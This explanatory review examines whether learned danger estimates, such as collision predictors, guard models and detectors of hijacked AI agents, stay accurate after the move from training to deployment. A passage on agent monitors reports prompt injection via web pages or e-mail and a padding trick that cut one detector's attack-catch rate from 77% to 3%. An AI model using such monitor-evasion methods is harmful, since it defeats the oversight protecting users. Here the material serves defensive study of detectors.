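# Do learned danger estimates stay accurate when a system moves from training to deployment?

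## What a danger estimate is and how moving to deployment can spoil it

A danger estimate is a learned output that indicates how likely or severe harm is for a given situation, action or whole system. Cars, robots and AI agents increasingly include a component that produces these estimates. Engineers usually train and test the component on simulated driving, on a curated dataset or in a sandbox (an isolated computer where mistakes do no harm). They then rely on it in deployment, on public roads, in physical robots or in real users' work. Conditions in deployment are never quite the same, so an estimate that was accurate in training and testing may be wrong there.

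A self-driving car's collision predictor uses the positions and speeds of nearby road users to estimate the chance of contact within the next few seconds, for example 3%. A warehouse robot may have a cost model, which predicts the total harm a movement will cause, counting one point for hitting a shelf and many more for hitting a person. An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or editing files. A classifier may check each command before it runs and estimate the chance that the command will destroy data or leak a password.

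The system usually acts on the score by comparing it with a threshold. If the score is higher, the system raises an alarm, brakes or blocks the action. Every threshold misses some share of the dangerous cases (the false-negative rate) and flags some share of the safe ones (the false-positive rate).

### Ranking and calibration

An estimate can be good in two largely independent ways. One is ranking, which is how well it scores dangerous cases above safe ones, whatever the actual numbers. The common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly drawn dangerous case scores higher than a randomly drawn safe one. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

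Calibration is agreement between stated and observed frequency: of the situations scored 10%, about one in ten should end in harm. (For a cost model the equivalent is that predicted and actual cost agree on average.) The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it for a classifier that names a class and attaches a confidence to it:

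$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

To compute it, one sorts the n predictions into M bins by confidence. In each bin B_m, one takes the gap between the share of correct predictions (acc) and the average confidence (conf). One then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. For a danger estimate, the share of cases that ended in harm replaces acc, and the average score replaces conf.

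Suppose 10 out of 100 situations end in harm. Three estimates score the situations as follows, with the scores grouped into ten equal bins and an alarm threshold of 50%.

| Estimate | Score on the 90 safe cases | Score on the 10 harmful cases | AUROC | ECE | Effect of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 60% | 70% | 1.0 | 0.57 | Fires on all 100 |
| Too low | 1% | 15% | 1.0 | 0.094 | Never fires |
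| Same for all | 10% | 10% | 0.5 | 0 | Never fires |

The estimates that run too high and too low both rank cases perfectly, but both are useless at the chosen threshold because the first raises false alarms and the second misses dangerous cases. The estimate that gives every case 10% has a perfect ECE but can't distinguish dangerous cases from safe ones. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model that always returns the base rate (how common danger is in the setting) is perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

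The table also shows that a low ECE on mostly safe data is weak evidence about danger. The estimate that misses every harmful case scores far better than the one that flags everything, because ECE weights each bin by its number of cases and most cases are safe. Where one case in 1,000 is harmful, an estimate that always outputs zero has an ECE of 0.001. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any single bin, and the table's too-low estimate does very badly on that measure (0.85).

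We should keep the two properties apart because they need different repairs. A threshold of 65% would correct every error made with the too-high estimate, and 10% would do the same for the too-low one. Finding the right threshold requires labelled cases from deployment, however, and no threshold can fix a bad ranking.

Real products can also rank danger well but be poorly calibrated. Guard models are language models that screen requests and replies for harm. They output a word such as "safe" or "unsafe" (*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, 2024), so a numerical score has to come from the probability the model gives to that word. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen guard models on benchmarks outside their training data. Qwen3Guard ranked best, averaging 94.06 on a 100-point ranking measure, against 92.66 for the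 researchers' own LLaDA-Guard. But Qwen3Guard had worse calibration, with an ECE of 0.1384 against 0.0875, and made worse decisions at a fixed 50% threshold, scoring 82.75 against 84.91 on F1, which combines missed dangers and false alarms.

### Four ways the data can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data an estimate was fitted or tuned on and the data it is used on. If X is what the component observes and Y is whether harm follows, *Shift Happens* (2021) defines a shift as any change in the joint distribution of X and Y. It is useful to ask which part of that distribution changed.

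Sometimes only the inputs change, which statisticians call covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a simple driving example, in which a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night. The images look different, but a pedestrian in the road is in as much danger as before. A perfect model would in principle stay accurate, since the relationship between situation and harm hasn't changed, but real models learn that relationship only for inputs like those in their training data.

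A detector of hijacked agents can become much less accurate when the agents use tools that were absent from its training data. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls and score whether an attacker has hijacked it, typically by planting instructions in a web page or e-mail that the agent reads. They hid a growing share of the tool names from the detectors. The AUROC of a small neural network that reads the sequence of calls fell from 0.936 when every tool was familiar to 0.674 when none were. At a threshold fixed in training, its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. A cruder model that ignores tool names stayed at an AUROC of 0.830 throughout, and it overtook the network when somewhere between a quarter and a half of the tool calls were unfamiliar.

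The cause was the network's placeholder for unknown tools. The training data never contained an unknown tool, so the placeholder's values were meaningless. When Abbasi and colleagues randomly blanked out a fifth of the tool names during training, the AUROC with no known tools rose to 0.794 and the false-positive rate stayed at or below 7%.

A second kind of shift, called base-rate shift, changes how common danger is but not what dangerous and safe cases look like. Developers often create it on purpose. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) notes that in medical data it often arises because the training set over-represents a rare class. A driving simulator may likewise be packed with near-crashes because ordinary driving would supply almost none. Tests of agent monitors also heavily over-represent danger. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations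 of hijack detectors and related monitors, and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test samples. None of the eleven varied that share.

The link between situation and harm can also change while the inputs stay the same (concept shift). *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes this for traffic signals, where the same number of vehicles in each lane can develop very differently over the next few minutes once the surrounding traffic pattern has changed. A collision predictor whose sensors don't register ice has the same problem, because a gap that is ample on dry asphalt is too short on ice. An agent's command to delete a folder is harmless in a sandbox that resets every night and ruinous on a company's server, though the text is identical. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) studies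 concept shift within a single task, where the world changes between what an agent saw and what it does, and examines which of those changes invalidate the action. Concept shift is the hardest kind of shift to notice, because a monitor that checks for unusual inputs won't find any.

Finally, the system's own choices can move the data. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gave this its name and lists traffic forecasts among its examples, since drivers who see the forecast change their routes. A collision predictor fitted to human driving is in the same position once it controls the brakes. It now meets the situations that its own braking creates, such as a driver behind who did not expect a sudden stop. An agent whose command a classifier has blocked may try another command to the same end, one that the classifier's training data never included. (A policy that engineers optimise against a cost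 estimate drifts toward the places where that estimate is too low, a related trouble.)

People also change their behaviour in response to a danger estimate, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats adversarial attacks as an example of this. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to each planted instruction, because their detectors had learned to rely on the length of tool outputs. The share of attacks caught by one detector, a logistic regression that combines tool names with behavioural features, fell from 77% to 3%. The researchers did not check whether the padded instructions would still fool an agent, so the result shows a weakness in the detector but not a working attack.

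Moving a system to deployment usually changes more than one thing at once. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) calls such joint shifts the most realistic category and warns that corrections designed for a single kind of shift do not handle them. Abbasi and colleagues tested a joint shift by training detectors on one benchmark's synthetic agent records and testing them on recorded runs from another benchmark, which had different tools, attacks and even label meanings. Every trained detector scored between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. The same designs scored 0.74 to 0.996 when trained within the second benchmark, so the task was learnable. The text-reading detector had partly learned accidental features of how the first benchmark's data was generated. Its strongest sign that a record was benign was the token "2026", which appeared in 74% of the benign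 training records and 5% of the attacked ones.

One monitor, a language model with a written prompt and no training on either benchmark, still ranked cases well after that move, with an AUROC of 0.930 on the new ones. Yet if 2% of sessions were attacks, fewer than one in ten of its alarms would be correct, for reasons other than its ranking.

### What a rare danger does to an alarm

Suppose a detector catches 90% of dangers and flags 1% of safe cases. Its developers test it on 100,000 cases, half of them dangerous. It raises 45,000 correct alarms and 500 false ones, so 98.9% of its alarms are correct.

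Now put it where one case in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 100,000 cases there are 100 dangers, of which it catches 90. There are also 99,900 safe cases, and 1% of those is 999. An alarm is now right 90 times in 1,089, or about 8% of the time. Nothing about the detector has changed. Its AUROC is the same as before, since that measure compares dangerous cases with safe ones and never asks how many there are of each. The general formula for the share of alarms that are right, which is called precision, is

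$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

with π for the base rate, TPR for the share of dangers caught and FPR for the false-positive rate.

The argument is old in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a modest installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which belong to real intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At a rate of one in 1,000, only around 2% are right, and Axelsson thought nobody would bother to check them. Catching more intrusions hardly raises this share, so false alarms are the limiting factor. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) applies the same calculation to defences against fraudulent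 callers and similar deceptions. If one interaction in 1,000 is an attack and the defence stops 90% of attacks, cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the share of alarms that are right from about 8% to 47.4%.

Measured detectors behave as the formula predicts. The combined logistic regression that Abbasi and colleagues built has a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every true one. They also found that precision depends on the kind of safe session. Against ordinary benign sessions, 11.7% of the detector's alarms would be right, but against innocent sessions built to look suspicious, only 3.9% would be. A precision figure therefore needs to be reported with both the base rate and the kind of safe case used.

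When the base rate is the only thing that has moved, a simple correction repairs the numbers. By Bayes' rule, the odds of danger for a case are the product of two factors: how much more typical the case is of dangerous situations than of safe ones, and the odds of danger in general. A change of base rate touches only the second factor, so one can swap the old value for the new:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

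Here p is the old probability, p′ is the corrected one, and π and π′ are the old and new base rates. In the example, an alarm was right 98.9% of the time, which is odds of 90 to 1. The old base-rate odds were 1 to 1 and the new ones are 1 to 999, so the corrected odds are 90/999, or about 0.09. That is a probability of about 8%, which matches the head count. A case that scored 90% in the balanced test drops to 0.9%.

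The correction makes the danger estimate accurate, but it does not help the detector tell dangerous cases from safe ones. It moves every score in the same direction without changing their order, so nine in ten alarms are still false.

The correction also needs the new base rate, which is usually unknown in deployment. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate it without labels. They correct the scores with a guessed base rate, use the average of the corrected scores as the next guess, and repeat until the guess settles. On artificial data with a true share of 10%, this method gave an estimate of 14.7% for a network trained on balanced classes, and the network's accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%. The estimate was close enough to help in that case, but if the true rate were one in 1,000, an error of a few percentage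 points would be many times larger than the rate itself.

The more serious limit is in the first factor, because Saerens and colleagues assume that cases within each class look the same as before. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) likewise notes that measured error rates carry over only under that condition. If the car now drives at night and its detector flags 5% of safe scenes instead of 1%, only 1.8% of alarms are correct, while the corrected formula still gives 8%. Conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to set a threshold that bounds an error rate, also assumes that new cases resemble those examples.

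Abbasi and colleagues tried to adjust detectors to a whole domain of unfamiliar tools without using labels. They reset the threshold on 200 unlabelled cases so that the detector would raise alarms as often as it had in the original test. This lowered the logistic regression's false-positive rate from 50–72% to 22–31%. When they instead assumed a 2% attack rate, the share of attacks the neural network caught fell to 12–27%.

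### Confidence under shift since 2017

These worries draw on a general finding from image classification. Researchers found in 2005 that the neural networks of the time were well calibrated, but Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that the much larger networks then in use were not. A 110-layer network was more accurate than an old 5-layer one but far too confident. They argued that this happens because a large network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence. They also found a simple remedy, temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by one constant chosen on held-out examples. They tested only on data from the same distribution as the training data, so their results show overconfidence but not whether calibration worsens when the distribution shifts.

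Ovadia and colleagues showed this decay in 2019. When they distorted images in 16 ways at five strengths, accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortion grew. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the median expected calibration error (ECE) across the distorted sets was 0.102 for a plain network, 0.072 with temperature scaling and 0.032 for an ensemble, which averages ten separately trained networks. Good calibration on the ordinary test set did not usually carry over to distorted data. For a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, temperature scaling made the probabilities worse.

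According to Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner's *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) showed that later model families were better calibrated than earlier ones and held up better under shift. Hekler and colleagues tested still newer image models and found them underconfident on familiar data, rather than overconfident like older models. The models' ECE fell as the images got worse, probably because shift raises confidence relative to accuracy and so offsets the underconfidence. Temperature scaling removes that underconfidence, so it could worsen calibration under shift. For one model under the heaviest distortion, it raised ECE by 0.034. When Hekler and colleagues adapted such models to medical images, calibration worsened along with accuracy, as it had in older models.

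*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested 420 models on eight tasks under natural shifts, such as a different hospital scanner. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and ensembles improved calibration further. Mixing some unrelated images into the calibration set also helped single models, though better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data.

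So the 2019 claim that uncertainty estimates get worse under shift, whatever the method, is no longer true of every model. However, a correction fitted on clean data still cannot be trusted on changed data. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that read satellite images, temperature scaling moved the ECE under heavy cloud from 0.400 to 0.403. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) still cites the result of Ovadia and colleagues as the starting point. Nearly all this evidence concerns confidence in a label such as "dog" or "pneumonia", so applying it to the probability of a crash is an inference, though a reasonable one.

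### Why harm is hard to score after the move

The obvious remedy is to recalibrate on outcomes collected in deployment, but this is especially hard for harm because it is rare and the labels come late. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who samples at random will read about 1,000 cases to find one, and will need far more to estimate the rate reliably. A reviewer who reads only the cases that raised an alarm will find false alarms but no missed dangers. A password that an agent leaks today may cause damage months from now, and until then the log shows a command that ran without trouble.

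The third difficulty is that a system that acts on its estimates removes the evidence needed to check them. Suppose a car meets 100 situations that its predictor correctly scores at 40%, so 40 would end in a collision if the car did nothing. The car brakes every time and prevents 38 of them. The log now shows two collisions in 100, and the predictor appears to overstate danger twentyfold. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes the same effect in warnings that a student may drop out, which turn out wrong if the help that follows works. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes between wanting a prediction to be accurate and wanting it to change what happens. If engineers retrain the car's predictor on that log, the scores for those situations fall below the braking threshold, the car stops braking and the collisions return.

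When a classifier screens an agent's commands, its mistaken approvals can come to light because those commands run, but nobody learns whether a blocked command would have done harm. Developers can observe outcomes unaffected by the estimate if they record its scores without acting on them, but then they don't stop the dangers it would have caught. Near people, that is acceptable only while something else, usually a human driver or operator, is there to prevent the harm, and those interventions also hide what would have happened.

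## A model car compared with its digital twin

Researchers can let a model car crash, so they can record every failure without anyone braking to prevent it, and they can repeat the same test in a simulator. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used such a car to check how well simulated tests predict physical ones. They drove a Donkey Car, an open-source, camera-guided car at 1:16 scale, on an 11-metre track and compared it with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the car, its camera and the track. In both settings they recorded the steering network's uncertainty as a simple danger estimate.

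### Six networks on one track

The car only had to follow the middle of the road, at no more than 5 km/h and with no traffic. A neural network turned each camera frame into a steering angle. Stocco and colleagues tested three published designs (NVIDIA's DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch). They drove 30 laps by hand on the physical track and 30 in the simulator, then trained one network of each design on each set of laps. Each of the six networks could drive 50 laps without leaving the road in the environment it was trained in.

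The study compares two networks of the same design, one trained on simulated images and one on real images. The physical car never ran a network trained in simulation, so no single danger estimate moved from one environment to the other. This limits what the study can show about deployment. An estimate trained only in simulation would probably encounter a bigger change when deployed on a physical car.

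### Uncertainty from random dropout

Engineers often train networks with dropout, which switches off a random selection of internal units at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. They normally turn dropout off once training ends. If they leave it on, a method called Monte Carlo dropout, the same image produces a slightly different steering angle on each pass. For T passes with outputs f₁(x) to f_T(x), the steering command μ and the uncertainty u are

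$$\mu(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x),\qquad u(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(f_t(x)-\mu(x)\bigr)^2$$

Suppose four passes give steering angles of 0.10, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.10, on a scale from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right). The steering command is their mean, 0.10, and their variance is 0.00005. If the passes instead give 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, the command is still 0.10, but the variance is 0.035, which is 700 times as high.

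Training pushes all the thinned-out versions of the network towards the same answer on familiar images but not on unfamiliar ones, so a high variance suggests that the car is somewhere it hasn't learned to drive. The variance can be low even when the car is in danger, because all the versions may agree on the same wrong angle. Since the variance is not a probability, a value of 0.01 does not mean that 1% of such situations end off the road. We can therefore ask whether the variance ranks dangerous situations above safe ones, and whether a threshold chosen in one environment suits another, but not whether it is calibrated in the strict sense.

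### What matched in normal driving

Without any disturbance, the steering angles of the simulated and physical cars were statistically indistinguishable for all three designs. Lateral position (the distance from the middle of the road) differed for all three, and the physical car made sharper and more frequent corrections. Uncertainty was higher on the physical car, but the difference was negligible for DAVE-2, small for Chauffeur and large for Epoch.

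Stocco and colleagues point out that anyone who had checked only the steering angles would have wrongly concluded that the simulator matched reality. A distribution of angles leaves out their order and timing, and a physical car responds to commands with a delay. They did not test a live alarm, but because uncertainty rose on the physical car, an alarm with a threshold taken from simulated driving would probably have gone off too often there, at least with Epoch.

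The simulated car used 64 passes per image, but the physical car used only 16, so that it could process about 20 images a second with limited graphics memory. Using fewer passes can't explain the physical car's higher uncertainty, because with the formula above it lowers the average variance, here by about 5%. It does make single readings less reliable. If the outputs are roughly normally distributed, a reading is typically off by about 37% with 16 passes and 18% with 64. These errors largely average out over a lap, but they would matter to an alarm that has to react within a few frames. A more serious problem is that the two cars ran different networks, which could differ in uncertainty even on the same road.

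The simulator reports the car's exact lateral position, but the physical car had no sensor for it, so Stocco and colleagues trained a network to estimate it from images. For training data, they took 5,362 simulated images with known positions and used an image-translation network to make them look real. They tested the estimates on 6,638 real images, taken with the car standing at five known positions across the road. The average error was 2.34 cm, about 4% of the road's width.

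The position estimates are accurate enough to compare paths, but less reliable for deciding whether the car has left the road. The edge of the road is at 2 on the scale used, and the car counts as off the road beyond 2.22. At the outer edge, the average error was 0.26, which is larger than this 0.22 margin. Some brief departures may therefore be wrongly labelled, though it is obvious without a position estimate when a car has left the track for good.

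### Corrupted and adversarial images

Every network drove well in normal conditions, so Stocco and colleagues had to disturb the images to produce failures. They used 19 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog, changes in brightness and loss of resolution, each at five strengths. They also made adversarial images by adding a fixed pattern, calculated to push the steering left or right, to every frame. Software added all of these disturbances to the camera frames in both environments, so the physical car never drove through real fog. Each network drove one lap with each disturbance in each environment, for a total of 642 runs.

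| Disturbance | Environment | Completed the lap | Left the road but returned | Left the road for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Simulator | 88 | 45 | 152 |
| Corruption | Physical car | 79 | 15 | 191 |
| Adversarial | Simulator | 4 | 4 | 28 |
| Adversarial | Physical car | 14 | 0 | 22 |

With corrupted images, failures were only slightly more frequent on the physical car (206 of 285 runs, against 197 in simulation), and Epoch completed more laps on the physical car than in simulation. The larger difference was in severity. In many runs where the simulated car left the road and recovered, the physical car did not recover. Stocco and colleagues scored severity from 0 to 15, with higher scores for leaving the road for good and for failing early in the lap. The average score was 37% higher on the physical car for DAVE-2, 29% higher for Chauffeur and 2% higher for Epoch. The simulation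 was most misleading for changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation, where the simulated cars completed 18 of 45 laps and the physical ones only 7.

Adversarial images had the opposite effect, causing 32 failures in 36 simulated runs but 22 on the physical car. Chauffeur failed 8 of its 12 simulated runs and none of its physical ones, while DAVE-2 failed every run in both environments. Stocco and colleagues suggest that real images are noisier and more varied, which makes a fixed pattern less effective. The simulator underestimated failures from one kind of disturbance and overestimated them from another, so no single safety margin could correct its results.

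The severity score was the same in both environments for 58% of the corruption tests and 56% of the adversarial ones. But each test was a single lap, so some of the mismatches could be due to chance. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, notes that simulators can give different results on repeated runs, which makes the gap harder to measure but is not part of it. Physical cars vary too. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran one physical test eight times and saw four failures.

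### Choosing which tests to repeat on the car

The most useful result concerns tests that the simulated car passed. Physical tests are slow, so it would help to know which of these tests the physical car is likely to fail. Stocco and colleagues took 86 tests that the car had passed in simulation and applied the simple rule of repeating a test physically only if its average uncertainty in simulation was above the median.

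| Network | Failures among tests the rule kept | Failures among tests it dropped |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 14 of 18 | 2 of 19 |
| Chauffeur | 6 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Epoch | 1 of 9 | 0 of 10 |
| All | 21 of 42 | 4 of 44 |

Half of the tests with high uncertainty failed on the physical car, compared with 9% of those with low uncertainty. The high-uncertainty tests made up about half of the total but included 21 of the 25 failures, while a random half would have included around 12. So the ranking from simulation still helped predict failures on the physical car, even though the level of uncertainty had changed.

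A threshold at the median drops about half of the tests by design, so the important result is how few failures were in the dropped half, not the 51% saving. Stocco and colleagues report 5% missed failures, but that is 4 out of all 86 tests. The false-negative rate, which is the share of failures that were missed, is 16%. All four missed failures were severe ones in which the car left the track for good. The paper also reports saving about 13 hours, although 44 tests at its own figure of five minutes each take less than four hours.

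Most of the evidence comes from DAVE-2. Chauffeur's results are consistent with this but include few failures, and Epoch had only one failure. Lateral position was no use for selecting tests, which left uncertainty as the only measurement in the study that worked. The results may have a simpler explanation, because stronger corruption probably raises both uncertainty and the chance of failure. If so, testing the strongest corruptions first might have worked just as well, but the study does not report that comparison.

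### SelfOracle and its 1% false-alarm rate

Developers choosing tests can look at a whole lap, but a live failure predictor has to raise an alarm while the car is moving, at a threshold they fixed in advance. In an early attempt, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018), Hecker, Dai and Van Gool trained a predictor on recordings of real driving in Switzerland. It learned to predict when a driving network would disagree with the human driver over the next two seconds, but it never ran on a car.

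Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a live predictor called SelfOracle and tested it in a driving simulator from the online-education company Udacity. SelfOracle doesn't examine the driving network at all. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. Having trained only on normal, sunny driving, the autoencoder rebuilds sunny scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the original image x and its rebuilt version x′, over all N pixel values:

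$$e=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

To turn this error into an alarm, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution (a skewed curve for positive quantities) to the errors from normal driving. They then chose an acceptable false-alarm rate ε and set the threshold θ so that only that share of the curve lay above it:

$$\theta=F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$$

where F is the curve's cumulative distribution. In one of their examples, the fitted curve has an average error of about 0.038, and a false-alarm rate of 1% gives a threshold of about 0.065. SelfOracle averages the error over several frames before comparing it with the threshold, so that one odd image doesn't set off the alarm. The method needs no examples of crashes, which is its main attraction.

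The test covered the same three network designs on three simulated tracks, in sunshine and in seven changed conditions that combined rain, snow, fog and a day-night cycle. An alarm counted as correct if it came during a three-second window that ended about four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, one of the two best versions gave false alarms in 0.2% of normal windows and in 5.2% of safe windows in changed conditions, about 26 times as often. It caught 56% of the failures, and the other caught 60%. The paper's headline figure of 77% comes from a looser threshold, at which false alarms rose from 4.6% in normal conditions to 11.9% in changed ones.

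SelfOracle still ranked situations well, with an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 1% setting only about one alarm in three was correct in changed conditions. This is because reconstruction error measures how unfamiliar an image is, and unfamiliar driving is often safe. A car that drives well through light rain still produces images that the autoencoder can't reconstruct. A few uneventful laps in the rain would have shown that the 1% rate held only in sunshine. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues also found that the predictions were almost as good six seconds before a failure as just before it. They warn that this may reflect their test tracks, where anomalies were almost always present, so SelfOracle may partly have detected bad weather rather than an approaching crash.

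The study ran entirely in one simulator. It shows that a false-alarm rate can fail to hold when only the weather changes, but it didn't test what further effect a physical camera and car would have.

### Later failure predictors

Both SelfOracle and the model-car study used small networks that do little more than turn images into steering angles. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared the two kinds of warning, again in the Udacity simulator. They used a score from 0 to 100 that penalises missed failures more than false alarms. Dropout uncertainty scored 76 and SelfOracle 75. An ensemble, which measures uncertainty by how much separately trained networks disagree, scored 90 with five networks and 94 with fifty. These scores are somewhat optimistic, because the paper reports each method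 at the alarm setting that worked best on the same failures used to score it.

SelfOracle did worst when the fault was in the driving network. Grewal and colleagues tested deliberately faulty networks in ordinary sunshine, where the images looked normal and gave SelfOracle little to detect. It caught only 57% of the networks' failures, against about 95% for dropout.

Newer work suggests that unfamiliar images can predict failure even less reliably in larger driving systems. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, used recordings of real driving to study a network that plans a car's path from camera images. They counted a failure when the planned path strayed more than two metres on average from the human driver's, or would have caused a collision that the human avoided. A score for how unusual the images were for the network had an AUROC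 of 0.500, which is chance. A probe (a small classifier that reads the network's internal activations) reached 0.844. A monitor that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.900, and adding the internal activations did not improve it.

Those scores partly reflect how easy it is to predict disagreement with a human. When Advani and colleagues instead tested predictions of whether the planned path would pass within one metre of another road user, both the probe and the simpler monitor scored only about 0.70. Unusual images did give some warning of errors in a different network that draws road maps. But no car followed the planned paths in any of these tests, so errors could not build up as they would on a road.

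Uncertainty estimates can also fail to warn of errors. According to *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026), forecasts of other road users' movements often go wrong in new traffic conditions while still looking plausible, and the reported uncertainty doesn't rise to match. The paper proposes accumulating evidence of error over time, instead of assessing one frame at a time as dropout and ensembles do.

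Other recent predictors still depend on simulators or artificial comparisons. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2025) projects the paths of nearby road users to find near misses in a simulator, then reruns those moments with small changes. This exposed 38% more failures than choosing the moments with SelfOracle. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) tests a monitor on a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car with missing or noisy distance readings. *Lost in Fog* (2026) examines driving models that explain their decisions in words. Under mild image noise, its alarm caught 78.7% of unsafe events with 4.1% false alarms, but it needs an undisturbed copy of each image for comparison, which a car on the road doesn't have.

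Of the few studies that have used physical vehicles, *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) comes closest to testing a real move from simulation. It fitted a risk model to simulated runs of a one-tenth-scale racing car with a conventional controller, then compared the model's predictions with runs of the physical car. The model correctly identified safe runs but missed failures, which began at much lower speeds than it predicted. The controller did not account for the car's sideways dynamics, which matter more as speed rises. The study's remedy is to add runs from the physical car to the training data.

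In 2025, Lambertenghi and colleagues returned to the Donkey Car with better measurements, using a motion-capture system that located the car to within about half a millimetre. The same camera-driven network, trained on real images, drove both the simulated and the physical car. With obstacles on and just after a bend, it failed all five simulated runs and none of the five physical ones. In a different room, it passed all three simulated runs and failed all three physical ones. Mixed reality, in which the real car drives while software blends virtual objects into its camera images, reproduced the physical failure counts in every scenario. The study compared failures and did not test a danger estimate, but a predictor trained on those simulated outcomes would have overestimated the danger in the first room and underestimated it in the second.

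*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tests a danger estimate on a physical Donkey Car. Its predictor estimates the probability that the car will stay safe over the next few steps, and the tests include darkness, blur, biased steering and delayed commands. The training data came from the same physical track, so the tests cover changed conditions but not a move from simulation to the physical car.

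A predictor that works on a model car must still be transferred to a full-size vehicle. *Small-Scale Testbeds for Connected and Automated Vehicles and Robot Swarms* (2025) treats moving from small to full scale as a separate problem from moving out of simulation. Road friction and the weight a vehicle carries vary in full-scale use, and roads shared with human drivers are hard to reproduce in a small testbed.

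## Crash-risk scores tested on recorded crashes

Researchers can test danger estimates on recordings of real crashes, since they can't crash full-size cars on public roads for a test. Large American studies have fitted volunteers' cars with cameras and radar, and the recordings include crashes and near misses. Researchers can compute a risk score for each moment before a crash and check whether the score would have given a useful warning.

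### Time-to-collision

The most common score is time-to-collision, the time until two road users would touch if neither changed speed or direction. For one car following another, it is

$$\mathrm{TTC}=\frac{\text{gap}}{v_{\text{follower}}-v_{\text{leader}}}$$

A car that is 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time-to-collision of 2 seconds. If the gap isn't closing, the time-to-collision is infinite. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) gives 1.5 seconds as a common threshold for danger. This calculation covers only motion along a single line, so researchers use two-dimensional versions for turning and crossing traffic. These project the outlines of both vehicles forward and find when they would first overlap.

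Time-to-collision doesn't depend on training data, but it can still be misleading. *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two cars merging at an intersection, one of which had braked to let the other through. The two-dimensional time-to-collision indicated the most danger, at 1.64 seconds, when the cars needed only 0.07 m/s² of extra relative acceleration to avoid touching. It jumped to infinity once their projected paths no longer met.

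Cheng and colleagues propose scoring danger by the smallest acceleration, in any direction, that would prevent a collision. They tested the score on 658 reconstructed crashes and about 44,000 conflicts that ended safely. Over the last 1.5 seconds before impact, it had an AUROC of 0.934, compared with 0.865 for the best older measure. But the crashes and the safe conflicts came from different databases, so differences in recording may explain some of the separation between them.

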